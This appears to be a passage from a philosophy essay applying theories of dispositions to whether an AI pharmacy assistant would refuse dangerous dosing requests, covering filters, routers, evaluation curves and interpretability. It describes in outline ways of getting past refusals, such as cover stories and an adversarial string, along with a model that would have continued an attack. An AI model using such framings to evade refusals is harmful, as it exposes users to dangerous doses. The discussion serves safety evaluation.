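The clause about keeping B deals with finks. The live wire on the reverse cycle has the property that makes a wire live, and if it kept that property while a conductor touched it, current would flow, so it correctly counts as live. The dead wire has no such property to keep. The clause classifies the router cases correctly for the same reason. Nothing in the permissive model's weights would combine with a dosing request to produce a refusal, so that model is not disposed to refuse, whatever the customer would have seen. The cautious model on the reverse-cycle router does have such a property, and it would have refused if the chat had stayed with it.

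This means supposing that the chat had not moved, although the router would have moved it. Lewis saw no contradiction in that. "If she had sent the request, the chat would have moved" and "if she had sent it and the chat had not moved, she would have got a refusal" can both be true, as in the example of the customer who might have added that she was a nurse.

Lewis held fixed only the property that causes the response, because holding everything inside the object fixed would prevent it from responding. A glass whose interior stayed exactly the same under a blow would not bend, vibrate or crack, and so it would not break. Similarly, a model can't reply to a request without changing internally as it processes the text.

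Lewis also had to rule out a subtler kind of fink, which Martin pointed out to him. Suppose the glass needs two properties to break, and it has one but would acquire the other only when struck. The property it already has would help cause the breaking, yet the glass is not fragile now. His full definition excludes this case by requiring B to be the object's entire contribution to the effect.

Masks are counterexamples to the reformed analysis. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break, so by Lewis's formula it is not disposed to break. Likewise, the cautious model keeps its weights when given the prompt about the novelist and the poisoner, and still answers. Supposing that B stays makes no difference in these cases, because nothing removes it.

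Mimics defeat it in a stranger way. The styrofoam has an intrinsic property, its microstructure, that gives it its distinctive sound, and the sound brings the Hater. So the blow and the microstructure together cause the breaking, and the formula counts the dish as disposed to break. In the pharmacy, the filter steps in because the model has written out a dose. The model's readiness to write out doses is intrinsic to it, and together with the request it causes a refusal to come back. Lewis's formula would thus credit the permissive model with a disposition to refuse because of the very property that makes it answer. (A filter that blocks requests before the model reads them doesn't cause this problem. The model never runs, so its weights cause nothing.)

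### Getting specific

Lewis knew about both kinds of case, but thought they raised questions about particular words rather than refuting his account. Properly stated, a poison is disposed to kill when somebody swallows it without the antidote. A fragile thing is disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process, which doesn't include being torn up by someone who hates styrofoam. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman later named this strategy "getting specific".

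Some disposition words apply even when the effect comes about indirectly. Lewis's example is HIV, which people call a lethal virus even though it kills mostly by disabling the body's defences so that other infections can take hold. "Refuse" can require a direct process or not. The pharmacy's manager mainly wants customers not to receive dangerous doses, so for her a refusal from the filter is as good as one from the model. A researcher who wants to know whether training made the model cautious will count only the model's own refusals. If the two compare refusal rates without settling which sense they mean, they may disagree even though they both understand how the product behaves.

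Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen used the same strategy to defend the simple analysis. They argue that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not disposed to break when struck. Since it would break if struck without packing, the conditional and the disposition agree. They treat finks and mimics the same way. On their view, the dish near the Hater is disposed to break when struck, but not disposed to break when struck with no Hater nearby.

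Choi's version has two steps. The first rewrites an everyday word such as "fragile" as an explicit disposition whose stimulus excludes the interfering factors and whose manifestation includes the right kind of process. The second applies the simple analysis to the result. For the pharmacy, the everyday word might be "cautious". A model is cautious if it is disposed to write a refusal itself when it receives a dosing request with no router, filter or cover story in play. Having that disposition means that it would write one if it received such a request. In every row of the table, the cautious model meets this condition and the permissive model does not. This one method handles all three kinds of counterexample and does not need the property B, whereas Lewis needs a different device for each kind.

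It also fits the way careful testers already talk. A tester who finds that a model refuses plain dosing requests but answers the novelist will normally report two results for two kinds of request, rather than a general disposition to refuse that the novelist masks.

*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that nobody can write the full list of exclusions without relying on the idea the list was meant to explain. For example, defining "fragile" as "would break if struck, provided nothing stops its fragility from showing" is circular. Choi himself admits that specifying the list is hard. Gundersen instead requires a counterfactual to hold only in standard or sufficiently nearby environments, but he doesn't say which environments those are.

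This objection has practical importance for language models because almost any text could be the framing that stops a model from refusing, whereas only a few familiar kinds of physical object can break a glass's fall. If a company says its model would refuse "unless something in the wording prevents it", no test could contradict the claim. The company can avoid this by listing the excluded framings in advance, but then the claim doesn't cover a framing that nobody thought to list. Specifying standard conditions doesn't help much either when the product is open to the public, because its normal users include people who try to persuade the assistant to comply.

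### Are dispositions intrinsic?

Another objection to Choi and Gundersen comes from one of Lewis's examples. A sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass, an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line. He does nothing to it, but resolves that if anybody ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. The glass would not break if struck, so Choi and Gundersen must say that it is not disposed to break. But its duplicates are disposed to break, and it seems implausible that exactly similar glasses could differ in what they are disposed to do.

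Lewis concluded that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature always have the same dispositions. He deliberately put the protector outside the glass, because people's intuitions are less clear about objects that carry their own fink inside them. He granted that the simple analysis is also plausible, but found it less plausible than the claim that dispositions are intrinsic.

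Exact duplicates are rare among glasses but common in software. The pharmacy's supplier can send the same file of weights to a hospital. If the pharmacy puts a filter around its copy and the hospital doesn't, Lewis's principle implies that the two copies still have the same dispositions, even if customers and nurses get very different results.

Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, rejects the principle. He argues that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He adds that Lewis is in a poor position to insist that dispositions are intrinsic, because Lewis's own analysis contains a counterfactual, whose truth depends on the surroundings. Hájek holds that Martin's dead wire isn't live but is disposed to conduct when touched, because the electro-fink would make it conduct. On his view, the everyday word "live" and the philosopher's phrase "disposed to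 conduct when touched" mean different things. The same distinction is useful in the pharmacy case, where the permissive model is not a cautious one even if, behind the filter, it is disposed to return refusals.

Lewis's principle also causes trouble for his treatment of masks. If getting specific lets him say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, then it differs in disposition from an unpacked duplicate, which plainly is so disposed. He used the sorcerer example to rule out such a difference. Busck Gundersen (2017), who is not the Gundersen of the earlier defence, reviewed the available ways of protecting Lewis's analysis from masks and mimics. She found that some fail and that the others work so well that they threaten to make Lewis's amendments unnecessary. By contrast, *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) proposes a reformulation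 meant to escape masking.

Hájek suggests two ways to describe cases like the sorcerer's glass. The first includes the environment in the stimulus, as Choi does. The second treats the object and its environment together as the bearer of the disposition, which may then be intrinsic to the combination but not to the object alone. AI companies do something like the second whenever they talk about a product instead of a model.

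### Whose disposition it is

Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weak pacifist whose brother is strong and willing to fight. Anyone who picks on Willie gets hurt, so in a sense Willie is dangerous to mess with. Lewis insists that the dangerous disposition is the brother's, because its causal basis is the brother's muscles and temper. By this reasoning, the disposition to refuse in the mimic case belongs to the filter, or to the system that includes the filter, and the permissive model, like Willie, doesn't have the disposition itself.

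Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass stays fragile in the box, so a tester must take care to measure the glass rather than the glass and box together. They distinguish several meanings of "the model": the bare function that training produced, that function with its instructions, sampling settings and filters, the model in a running exchange with users, and the full product with its search tools and fact-checkers. Each has its own dispositions, and in their view none is always the right one to test. They recommend that every evaluation cover the system that users meet and that safety evaluations examine the base model more closely, because enough pressure can overcome its safeguards, just as a strong enough shake can break the glass inside its box.

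The example of the glass in its box also explains why people can describe one filter in two ways. The filter masks the permissive model's disposition to answer dosing requests by stopping it from showing. It also mimics a disposition to refuse them, because it produces refusals that the model would not have written. A supplier worried about leaks will care about the masked disposition, since anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter.

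Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary with a rule they call the fixed point perspective. If testers hold a feature constant across all their evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. A feature they vary is a background condition, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. Researchers vary prompts, filters, sampling methods and even the way the software splits text into tokens, so Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, the part that scores possible next tokens. They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention. When the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they are willing to say it creates a new model.

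The rule makes much loose talk more precise, but it makes the bearer depend on who is testing. The pharmacy ran all 2,000 requests through the finished product, so by its practice the filter is part of "the model", whereas the supplier tries the same weights with a dozen different filters, so by its practice the filter is not. Both can follow the rule and still use the same name for different things. A feature that the pharmacy held fixed in testing may also change in use, for instance when somebody updates the filter. Harding and Sharadin could reply that their rule concerns the science of evaluation, which needs only a convention that its practitioners share. But a customer or a court needs to know which bearer the speaker meant.

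Other philosophers have begun to treat this as a question about how to count AI systems. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) write in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature assumes some answer to what makes two language models the same one, without a framework for deciding it. They propose four levels of analysis, partly by analogy with software, where two people can be said to use "the same" word processor on different computers and in different versions. *How to Count AIs* (2026) approaches the question through legal liability. Its example is an agent that starts out as one version of Claude and over time receives new weights, modified standing instructions and new conversations. Somebody who copies this agent must decide whether to copy the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or the whole conversation as well. Each choice carries over a different set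 of dispositions, and only the first produces Lewis's exact duplicate of the bare model.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these they are dealing with. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a deployed model as usually "a name behind an API" (a connection through which other programs send it text). The provider may store the weights at lower precision, add default instructions or change how long the model reasons, and any of these can change the answers. The paper's method, which identifies a model from its one-word answers to forty questions, picked the right one of 94 models 92.5% of the time. The researchers also found that 92 of the 96 services they checked matched the advertised model. So an auditor has a fair chance of identifying the bare model behind a name, but she has only hints about what surrounds it, such as a bill for more tokens than she sent.

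All of this assumes that if the filter matters to the disposition, the filter must be part of the bearer. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that it need not be, because some dispositions are extrinsic. She doesn't have to say that fragility is one of them. A key has the power to open a certain door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power, though the key itself hasn't changed. A person's weight, understood as a disposition to push down a scale, is smaller on the Moon. If McKitrick is right, duplicates can differ in their dispositions, and Lewis's objection to Choi and Gundersen is much weaker.

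On this view, one could say that the permissive model itself is disposed to return refusals because of the filter around it, just as the key can open the door because of the lock. The model would lose that disposition if the hospital ran it without a filter. Assigning the disposition to the whole system avoids this result and makes clearer what the hospital would be missing. But both descriptions fit the facts, and under either one the pharmacy cannot assure the hospital that the weights alone will refuse.

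The pharmacy can now answer its question about the unsent request, though the answer depends on whether the disposition belongs to the system or the model. With the permissive model and the filter on its drafts, "the system would have refused" is true. "The model would have refused" is false if it means that the model would have written the refusal, because the model would have written out the dose. With the cautious model and the reverse-cycle router, the system would have answered her, but the model she was chatting with would have refused if the request had reached it. That condition matters because "if she had asked" could mean either that she had pressed send or that the request had reached the model.

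Anthropic's claim about what its filters would have blocked is likewise about a system, and it can be true even if the model alone would have continued its attack.

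## The powers view, on which something in the system makes the claim true

Lewis defended the conditional analysis against finks by adding a property of the glass itself, its causal basis. Powers theorists think the account should start with such a property. On their view, a glass would break if struck because it is fragile, and an assistant would refuse a dosing request because it has the power to refuse one. The power explains the conditional, rather than the reverse. Schrenk notes that finks and masks did a lot to persuade philosophers that dispositions are real, irreducible properties.

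The dispute is about truthmakers, the things in the world that make statements true. A series of events recorded in the pharmacy's logs makes "the assistant refused 1,980 requests" true. The customer's unsent request left no such event, so the possible-worlds account appeals to other worlds, where she pressed send. Jacobs (2009), in *A powers theory of modality*, objects that other worlds are the wrong kind of thing to make such a claim true. His example is that he could have been a truck driver. If a book somewhere in the rainforest contained a story in which he drove a truck, nobody would think the book was the reason he could have driven one. Most philosophers who use possible worlds treat them as abstract representations, which Jacobs finds no more relevant than the book. He says he could have been a truck driver because he has the right height, strength and eyesight, and because people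 like that can drive trucks. He grants that this appeal to intuition doesn't refute anyone, and sets out to build an alternative.

### From powers to "could" and "would"

Andrea Borghini and Neil Williams proposed in 2008 that a state of affairs is possible if some actual disposition has it as a manifestation. On this view, the assistant could have refused the customer because it now has a disposition to do so. Critics can easily imagine states of affairs that no actual thing could bring about, but Borghini and Williams doubt that everything people can imagine is possible.

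The pharmacy wants a stronger claim, about what the assistant *would* have done. According to Jacobs, the "if" part of a counterfactual picks out a collection of properties. The counterfactual is true when that collection is a power that, whenever exercised, brings about what the "then" part describes. In the pharmacy's case, the collection includes the model's weights, its instructions, the filters and the arrival of the customer's text.

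His formal version replaces possible worlds with chains. A stage is a partial description of how things are, such as "the request has arrived and the filter is on". A chain is an endless sequence of stages

S₀, S₁, S₂, …

in which each stage is a power to bring about the next. To check "if A, then B would follow" in a chain, find the first stage that settles whether A holds. If A holds there, B must hold at the next stage. The counterfactual is true if no chain breaks this rule. The powers that exist determine which chains there are, so the system needs no other worlds. It does need the relation "is a power to bring about", which Jacobs doesn't define in simpler terms. Anyone who found "would" mysterious may find this relation just as mysterious.

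Jacobs also has a simple account of context. Whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults depends on which weapons the speaker includes in the "if" part. Once the speaker has chosen them, the answer depends only on what the chosen properties are powers for.

In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Barbara Vetter explains dispositions in terms of "can" instead of "would". Dictionaries define "fragile" as "liable to break" and "transmissible" as "capable of being transmitted", without mentioning any condition. A spoon, a fall or a soprano's voice may break a glass, and these causes have little in common, so Vetter identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone. Fragility is the disposition to break, and a fragile glass is one that can break easily. In *Potentiality*, Vetter (2015) extends this idea to a wider family of properties, including abilities, and uses them as the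 basis for a general account of possibility. The word "fragile" is vague and its meaning shifts with context, but Wang explains in a commentary on the book that potentialities belong to the objects themselves.

This suits language models in one respect, because people can ask for a dangerous dose in any language, in verse or in a spreadsheet, and nobody could list all the triggers of a disposition to refuse. But "it can refuse" is a very weak claim. Even the permissive model behind the pharmacy's filter can refuse, because random sampling gives almost any reply some small probability. The important difference between models is how easily they refuse, and Vetter does hold that potentialities come in degrees.

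In *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, Vetter also suggests that the counterfactual "if p were the case, q would be the case" is true when all the contextually relevant systems have a disposition with p as its stimulus and q as its manifestation. The packed glass would not break if struck, because the glass and its packing together lack the disposition for the glass to break. The choice of bearer, a serious problem for the conditional view, becomes part of what the claim about the pharmacy's assistant means.

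This formula mentions a stimulus again, although Vetter said that dispositions don't need one. In *Replies*, she deals with this in the case of solubility by putting the stimulus inside the manifestation, so a water-soluble tablet is disposed to dissolve-in-water. The assistant would then have a potentiality to refuse-a-dosing-request. This is a little artificial, and somebody still has to decide which requests are dosing requests.

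Bird asks how analysing an everyday concept like "disposition" could tell us anything about the foundations of possibility. Vetter answers that ordinary language only clarifies the concepts, and that she has separate arguments for extending them to the laws of physics. Bird's worry is less serious for chat assistants, since nobody thinks a power to refuse is fundamental. If such a power exists, it derives from more basic powers in the hardware.

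### Tendencies that pull against each other

Jacobs requires every exercise of a power to have the same result. In *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum deny that powers ever guarantee their effects. On their view, a power tends towards its effect, which is more than being able to produce it but less than having to produce it.

They draw powers as vectors, arrows on a line between two outcomes. An arrow's direction shows which outcome the power tends towards, and its length shows how strongly. Adding the arrows gives the overall tendency. The effect occurs when the overall tendency reaches a threshold.

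Suppose the line runs from helping to refusing, with refusal as the positive direction, and that the assistant refuses when the total reaches 5. (All the numbers are invented.) When a plain dosing request arrives, the assistant's tendency to refuse has a strength of 8 and its tendency to help has a strength of 2:

8 − 2 = 6

The total is above the threshold, so the assistant refuses. Now the customer adds her story about writing a novel, which pushes towards helping with a strength of 3:

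8 − 2 − 3 = 3

The assistant answers because of the story, although its tendency to refuse is still 8 and its tendency to help is still 2. If the pharmacy adds an instruction to be careful about doses, worth 2 in the direction of refusal, the total returns to 5 and the assistant refuses again, even though the story is still there.

Mumford and Anjum use cases like this to argue that causes do not necessitate their effects. If the original two tendencies had necessitated a refusal, the refusal would have followed whatever else was present. Adding the story prevented it, so the tendencies did not necessitate a refusal even when one followed. A determinist will reply that the full cause included the absence of any such story. But Mumford and Anjum are unwilling to count absences as causes, and a list of everything that must be absent would never end.

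The determinist has a better case with software than with matches. At temperature zero, the model's reply depends on its weights, the program that runs it and one finite text. Nobody has to list what is absent from the text, because the text is complete. Mumford and Anjum could still point out that a power cut might stop the reply.

Vetter would describe the example differently. She holds that the more a thing is disposed to do something, the less it is disposed not to do it, so a model can't be strongly disposed both to refuse dosing requests and not to refuse them. The two accounts are compatible if the arrows stand for separate influences inside the model and Vetter's degrees describe what the model as a whole is inclined to do.

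A bigger problem for the vector model is that a tester can't work out the individual arrows from the reply. The story might have weakened the tendency to refuse from 8 to 5 without adding any push, and the total would still be 5 − 2 = 3. The AI system would then have lost some of its caution while the story was in the conversation. A tester needs evidence beyond that one reply to show that both tendencies remain at full strength.

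### The dormitive virtue

Saying that a model refused because it has the power to refuse sounds empty. It resembles an explanation in Molière's last play, where a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two arguments behind the joke. The first is that a disposition is linked to its manifestation by definition, and a definitional link is not causal. The second, which Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson made in 1982, is that a disposition's causal basis is already enough to produce the effect, so a disposition distinct from its basis would play no part in causing it.

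Powers theorists can reply that the doctor in the joke did say something, though not much. He attributed the patient's sleep to the opium, when the cause might have been tiredness. Similarly, someone who credits the pharmacy's model with a power to refuse is denying that a filter wrote the refusals. This is a substantial claim, and it is false in the second pharmacy because a filter did write them.

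Several philosophers have answered the argument about causes. David Armstrong held that a disposition is its causal basis, so the two can't compete. Jonathan Schaffer points out that an effect often has more causes than it needs. When a big rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough, but it would be odd to say that one half did nothing. Jacobs holds that a basic property is both a quality and a power, so a chemist who works out how morphine acts on the brain is describing opium's power in more detail, not replacing it.

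These replies show that powers may be causes. But "it has the power to refuse" is still not a good explanation of a refusal, because a good explanation would have to describe whatever in the system is equivalent to the chemistry.

### The Humean alternative

Followers of David Hume, known as Humeans, think the world need not contain powers. Jacobs describes the world as they see it as a vast mosaic of particular facts, none of which necessitates any other. The properties in the mosaic are categorical, which means their nature doesn't include how things that have them would behave. Many Humeans take the laws of nature to be regularities in the mosaic. On this view, the pharmacy's claim is true because of the electrical states that store the weights, the regularities those states follow, and what happens in similar possible worlds.

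Armstrong, who thought laws were more than regularities, also wanted to explain dispositions by categorical properties and laws. He objected that a power points to an event that may never happen. A power to refuse the customer's message would involve a relation to a refusal the system never wrote.

Toby Handfield replies that Armstrong's own laws have the same feature, since they too concern events that never occur. Powers theorists also challenge the Humean to say what a property is apart from everything it does. If negative charge is only contingently connected to repulsion, it might have made electrons attract each other. Jacobs answers that a property that did that would not be negative charge. But he admits that the Humean theory is simple and powerful, and compares it to a beautifully constructed conspiracy theory.

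The Humean and the powers theorist can agree that the assistant would have refused because of its weights, software and hardware, given the laws of physics. They disagree about where those laws come from. No test of a chat assistant could settle that disagreement, and it hardly matters for the pharmacy. The Humean relies on regularities that hold throughout physics, not on the 1,980 refusals in the logs. Lewis, the best-known Humean, is therefore closer here to the powers theorist than to somebody who only counts refusals, because he and the powers theorist both need something in the system that produces the refusals.

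### What the basis could be in a neural network

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson define the causal basis of a probabilistic disposition as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the relevant chance of the manifestation. A model's complete set of weights nearly meets this definition, because once the software and settings are fixed, the weights and the text of the request determine the probability of each reply. But the same weights are also the basis of the model's disposition to write limericks, so citing all of them explains a refusal little better than citing a "dormitive virtue" explains why opium causes sleep.

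Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have found patterns of activity that tend to appear when a model refuses and that help produce the refusal. This is good evidence that at least some refusals have an identifiable basis inside the model.

However, such a pattern exists only while the model is processing text, and according to the powers theorist, an idle assistant still has the power to refuse. The lasting basis of that power must be whatever in the stored weights would produce the pattern. This basis may differ between two models that refuse the same request, just as some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules.

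Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that interpretability methods are too fragile to be relied on alone. They discuss whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but some of their worries also apply to refusal. One common tool is the probe, a small separate program that learns to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. They cite a probe that was trained on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones, so it had detected something narrower than truth. A probe might also detect what experts widely believe rather than what is true, since the two would usually give the same answers.

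A feature that seems to stand for refusal could instead be responding to medical vocabulary or to the apologetic tone of a typical refusal. To find out, the pharmacy would have to test it on harmless medical questions, dangerous questions about other subjects, and apologies that aren't refusals. Friedman and Duede call for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail, and want testers to vary the prompts, instructions, tools and conversation history. They borrow a comparison from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

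Friedman and Duede are right that behaviour has to come first, since without refusals to explain, nobody would know which feature to look for. But a causal basis only has to help produce the refusals. It doesn't have to represent anything or meet the standards for a belief, so we don't need to ask whether the model really believes something or merely accepts it. Behavioural tests also have limits, since, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, a result in one context may not hold in another.

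The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, as in the case of the novelist. If the refusal feature is as active with the story as without it, that supports the view that the story outweighs an intact tendency to refuse. If the feature nearly disappears, the story has probably weakened the tendency itself. The reply is the same in both cases. (The comparison is only rough, because the amount of activity in a feature needn't match the strength of a tendency.)

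Looking inside the model helps the pharmacy less with the customer's own message than with messages that nobody has written down. Seeing which features her draft would activate requires running the model on it, which would also give the probability of a refusal directly. For unwritten messages, internal evidence can show whether the refusals in the tests came from one source that new requests would also engage. In the second pharmacy, an engineer who inspected the filter would see at once that it could refuse only the stored requests.

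## The probabilistic view, on which dispositions come in degrees

The second pharmacy's filter can refuse only 1,980 of the immense number of requests that a customer might type. That alone seems a good reason to deny that its assistant is disposed to refuse dosing requests. A frequency theorist would also appeal to a proportion, but this proportion mostly covers requests that nobody has sent. Some philosophers have based accounts of dispositions on proportions of possible cases, and some AI researchers now want to measure AI systems in a related way.

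### Counting possible cases

The best-known account comes from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who published it in 2007 and 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in roughly this form:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases

A C-case is a scenario that specifies everything that could causally affect whether M happens. For a glass, it specifies how hard the blow is, where it lands and whether there is any packing. For the pharmacy's assistant, it specifies details such as the exact text of the request, the earlier conversation and the standing instructions.

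Manley and Wasserman wanted to handle a kind of counterexample they called an Achilles' heel. A sturdy concrete block might survive nearly any blow but split if something hit one particular spot at one particular angle. Suppose a builder nearly dropped a hammer on that spot at that angle yesterday. If anything had struck the block, it would have been that hammer, and the block would have split. The simple conditional analysis therefore counts the block as disposed to break when struck, which seems wrong. The hammer changes nothing in the block beforehand and breaks it in the ordinary way, so it isn't a fink, a mask or a mimic. Choi could exclude blows to the weak spot from the stimulus, but most solid objects have a weak spot, and each would then need its own definition of "fragile".

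A chat assistant can have an Achilles' heel too. Suppose the first pharmacy's assistant refuses dosing requests in almost any wording, but answers if a particular meaningless string of twenty characters follows the question. The customer copied part of her draft from a web page, and the string came with it. If she had pressed send, the assistant would have answered. On Manley and Wasserman's account, the assistant is still disposed to refuse dosing requests, because it would refuse in nearly all cases.

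The account treats masks in the same way. A packed glass is fragile because it would break in many of the cases where someone strikes it, even if it would not break while packed. The account also allows comparisons, unlike a plain conditional, which has no degrees. One assistant is more disposed to refuse than another if it would refuse in a greater proportion of cases.

The drawback of this view is that the assistant can be disposed to refuse dosing requests even though it would not have refused the customer's. The proportion is only a guide for people who don't know the details of the case, so anyone who knows about the string should ignore it.

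The "suitable" proportion depends on the disposition and the conversation, and it needn't be a majority. People call a vase fragile even if it would survive most of the knocks it might get. A regulator might say that an assistant is disposed to give out dangerous doses if it would do so in one case out of a thousand.

Vetter identifies a disposition by its manifestation alone, so Vetter's version omits C. One thing is more disposed to M than another if it would M in more cases, and a thing is simply disposed to M if it would M in a large enough share of the relevant cases. The two versions can rank assistants differently. On Vetter's version, an assistant that refuses everything, including questions about opening hours, is more disposed to refuse than the pharmacy's assistant. On the version with C, the two assistants may be equally disposed to refuse if C is the arrival of a dosing request.

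Michael Fara's 2005 account allows for exceptions without counting cases. It relies on habituals, sentences such as "Mary smokes after dinner" that stay true if Mary occasionally skips a cigarette. For Fara, an object is disposed to M when C if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it Ms when C. The assistant is therefore disposed to refuse dosing requests if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it refuses them, and the twenty-character string is only an exception. A habitual can also be true without any instances. "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" can be true of Mary's job although no such mail has ever come, so the account can also apply to an assistant that nobody has tested.

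But a habitual like the one about Antarctica seems to need explaining as much as a disposition does. It is also unclear how many exceptions a habitual can have and still be true. "It breaks when struck" sounds false of a glass that spends its whole existence in packing, even if the glass is fragile.

### How to weigh infinitely many cases

The main objection to proportion accounts is that there are infinitely many C-cases, and infinite collections have no obvious proportions. Listing the same cases in a different order can change the share of refusals, as it can with the frequentist's infinite sequence of replies.

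Somebody therefore has to assign weights to the cases, and different weights give different answers. Take a glass that breaks if something hits it at more than 5 metres per second, and consider only blows of up to 10 metres per second. Equal weight could go to equal ranges of speed or to equal ranges of energy, and nothing about the glass favours either choice. The glass breaks in half the cases on the first weighting and in three quarters on the second, because energy is proportional to the square of speed.

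Software avoids part of this problem because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible requests is finite, though enormous. But weighting them equally would be useless, because the result would mostly reflect how the assistant handles texts that hardly anyone cares about. Nearly all possible texts of any length are gibberish, and most of those that contain a dosing request consist of the request followed by pages of random characters.

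The pharmacy could give more weight to the requests that customers are likely to send, as in an operational profile. The Achilles' heel then gets almost no weight until somebody publishes the string and attackers start adding it to every request. The pharmacy could instead give more weight to cases close to the actual one, or to those where a wrong answer would do most harm. All of these weightings are reasonable, and they may lead to different conclusions about whether the same unchanged assistant is disposed to refuse.

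### Probability as a disposition

In papers of the late 1950s, Karl Popper gave dispositions degrees of strength in another way, by proposing that a probability is itself a disposition, which he called a propensity. AI evaluators use the word more loosely. Popper had earlier defended a frequency theory, and he gave it up partly because of an example with two dice. In a very long series of throws, a loaded die lands on six a quarter of the time, but two or three of the throws are made with a fair die. The frequency of sixes in the whole series is still 1/4, but the probability of a six on the fair throws is surely 1/6, even though they belong to the same series. Popper concluded that the probability comes from the conditions that produce each throw.

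Those conditions are present every time, so Popper could speak of the probability of a single throw, which von Mises had refused to do. He wanted single-case probabilities for quantum physics, where one atom seems to have a definite chance of decaying within the hour. On his view, the assistant could have had a 0.99 propensity to refuse the customer's message that evening, whether or not it ever received another. Frequencies are effects of a propensity and evidence for it. If each of 2,000 independent runs has a 0.99 chance of ending in a refusal, the number of refusals will usually fall between about 1,971 and 1,989. Batches with 1,980 and 1,974 refusals can therefore come from the same propensity, which can be defined without an infinite sequence of runs.

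In later work, Popper tied the propensity of a single event to the entire physical situation at the time. Such a situation never recurs, so no frequency can test a claim about the event's propensity. Donald Gillies objected that this makes propensities metaphysical, and he defends a long-run version instead. He defines a propensity as the tendency of a set of repeatable conditions to produce, over many repetitions, a frequency close to a certain number. He treats probability as a theoretical quantity, like mass, and connects it to data through a rule that rejects a hypothesis if it makes the observed count too unlikely. Conditions can have a propensity even if nobody repeats them, so an untested assistant can have one. But Gillies holds that a single message has no objective probability, only a degree of belief that somebody may reasonably base on the long-run figure.

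Popper and Gillies both need a description of the conditions, so propensity theories share the frequency theory's problem of deciding which cases belong together. Their disagreement is smaller for language models, because an engineer can restore the model and send it the same text again, which makes Popper's single case nearly as repeatable as Gillies would want. They would still disagree about whether the resulting number was a fact about that one evening.

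Paul Humphreys raised a different difficulty in the 1980s. If a dangerous request gives the assistant some probability of refusing, the rules of probability also yield a probability that a refused request was dangerous. This second probability is useful to anyone reading the logs, but it can't be a propensity, because a refusal has no tendency to bring about the request that came before it. So at least some probabilities are not dispositions, though others may be.

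### The response function

Voudouris and colleagues also give dispositions a probability, but they don't reduce it to one number. They want testers to estimate a response function,

p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given certain features π of the situation and certain properties θ of the system. A materials engineer does something similar when she reports how likely a sheet of glass is to break at each level of force. She doesn't need to decide how common each force is, so the problem of weights doesn't arise at this stage.

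Which features belong in π depends on the kind of disposition. A capability varies with the demands of the task. For the pharmacy assistant's ability to work out a child's dose, the relevant features might be the number of steps and the size of the numbers. A propensity, in the evaluators' sense, varies with incentives, such as how well the user justifies the request, how vulnerable the user seems, or whether somebody seems to be monitoring the chat.

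Voudouris and colleagues call propensities and capabilities conceptually independent, though they allow for other kinds of disposition. In practice the two can be hard to separate. When an assistant answers a dosing question hidden in a spreadsheet, the log looks the same whether the assistant was willing to help, which concerns a propensity, or failed to notice the danger, which concerns a capability.

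The proposed method has four steps. The tester first defines the subject, for instance the finished product rather than the bare model. She then forms a hypothesis about which features of the situation cause the behaviour to vary. Next she turns those features into scales, which she must do without looking at how the system performs, because otherwise "difficult" will mean "whatever the system fails at". Finally she varies the features systematically, with repeated runs, and estimates the probability of the behaviour at each point. She doesn't need to know the mechanism inside the model.

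Suppose the pharmacy's hypothesis is that refusals depend on the strength of the user's justification, s. Raters who have not seen any replies score it from 0, for a request with no reason attached, to 10, for a detailed and convincing professional reason. After many runs the testers fit this curve (the numbers are invented):

p(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5 − 0.6s)))

Here s is the only feature in π, and the numbers 5 and 0.6 describe the system, so they make up θ. The probability of a refusal is about 0.99 at s = 0, 0.88 at s = 5 and 0.27 at s = 10. It falls to one half at about s = 8.3. If the raters scored the customer's story about a novel at 8, her request would have had a 55% chance of a refusal, so "it would have refused" would be a poor summary.

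The average refusal rate depends on which values of s the testers sample. If they send an assistant 1,940 requests at s = 0 and 60 at s = 5, they should expect 1,980 refusals, or 99%. For the same assistant, they should expect 71% with equal numbers of requests at 0, 5 and 10, and only 27% with all the requests at 10. Two different assistants can also have the same average. Another assistant might refuse 99% of requests however good the justification, and it would also get 99% on the first test, although it would refuse far more often than the first assistant at s = 10.

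Voudouris and colleagues also hope to use such curves where testing is too dangerous, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. This is the most ambitious and least secure part of the proposal. If the pharmacy stopped testing at s = 5, its curve would predict a refusal rate of 27% at s = 10, but the same results would fit an assistant whose refusal rate never drops below 85%. Engineers can extrapolate because they have a well-tested theory of materials. As Voudouris and colleagues stress, nobody has such a theory for AI systems yet.

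### Averages, red teams and item response theory

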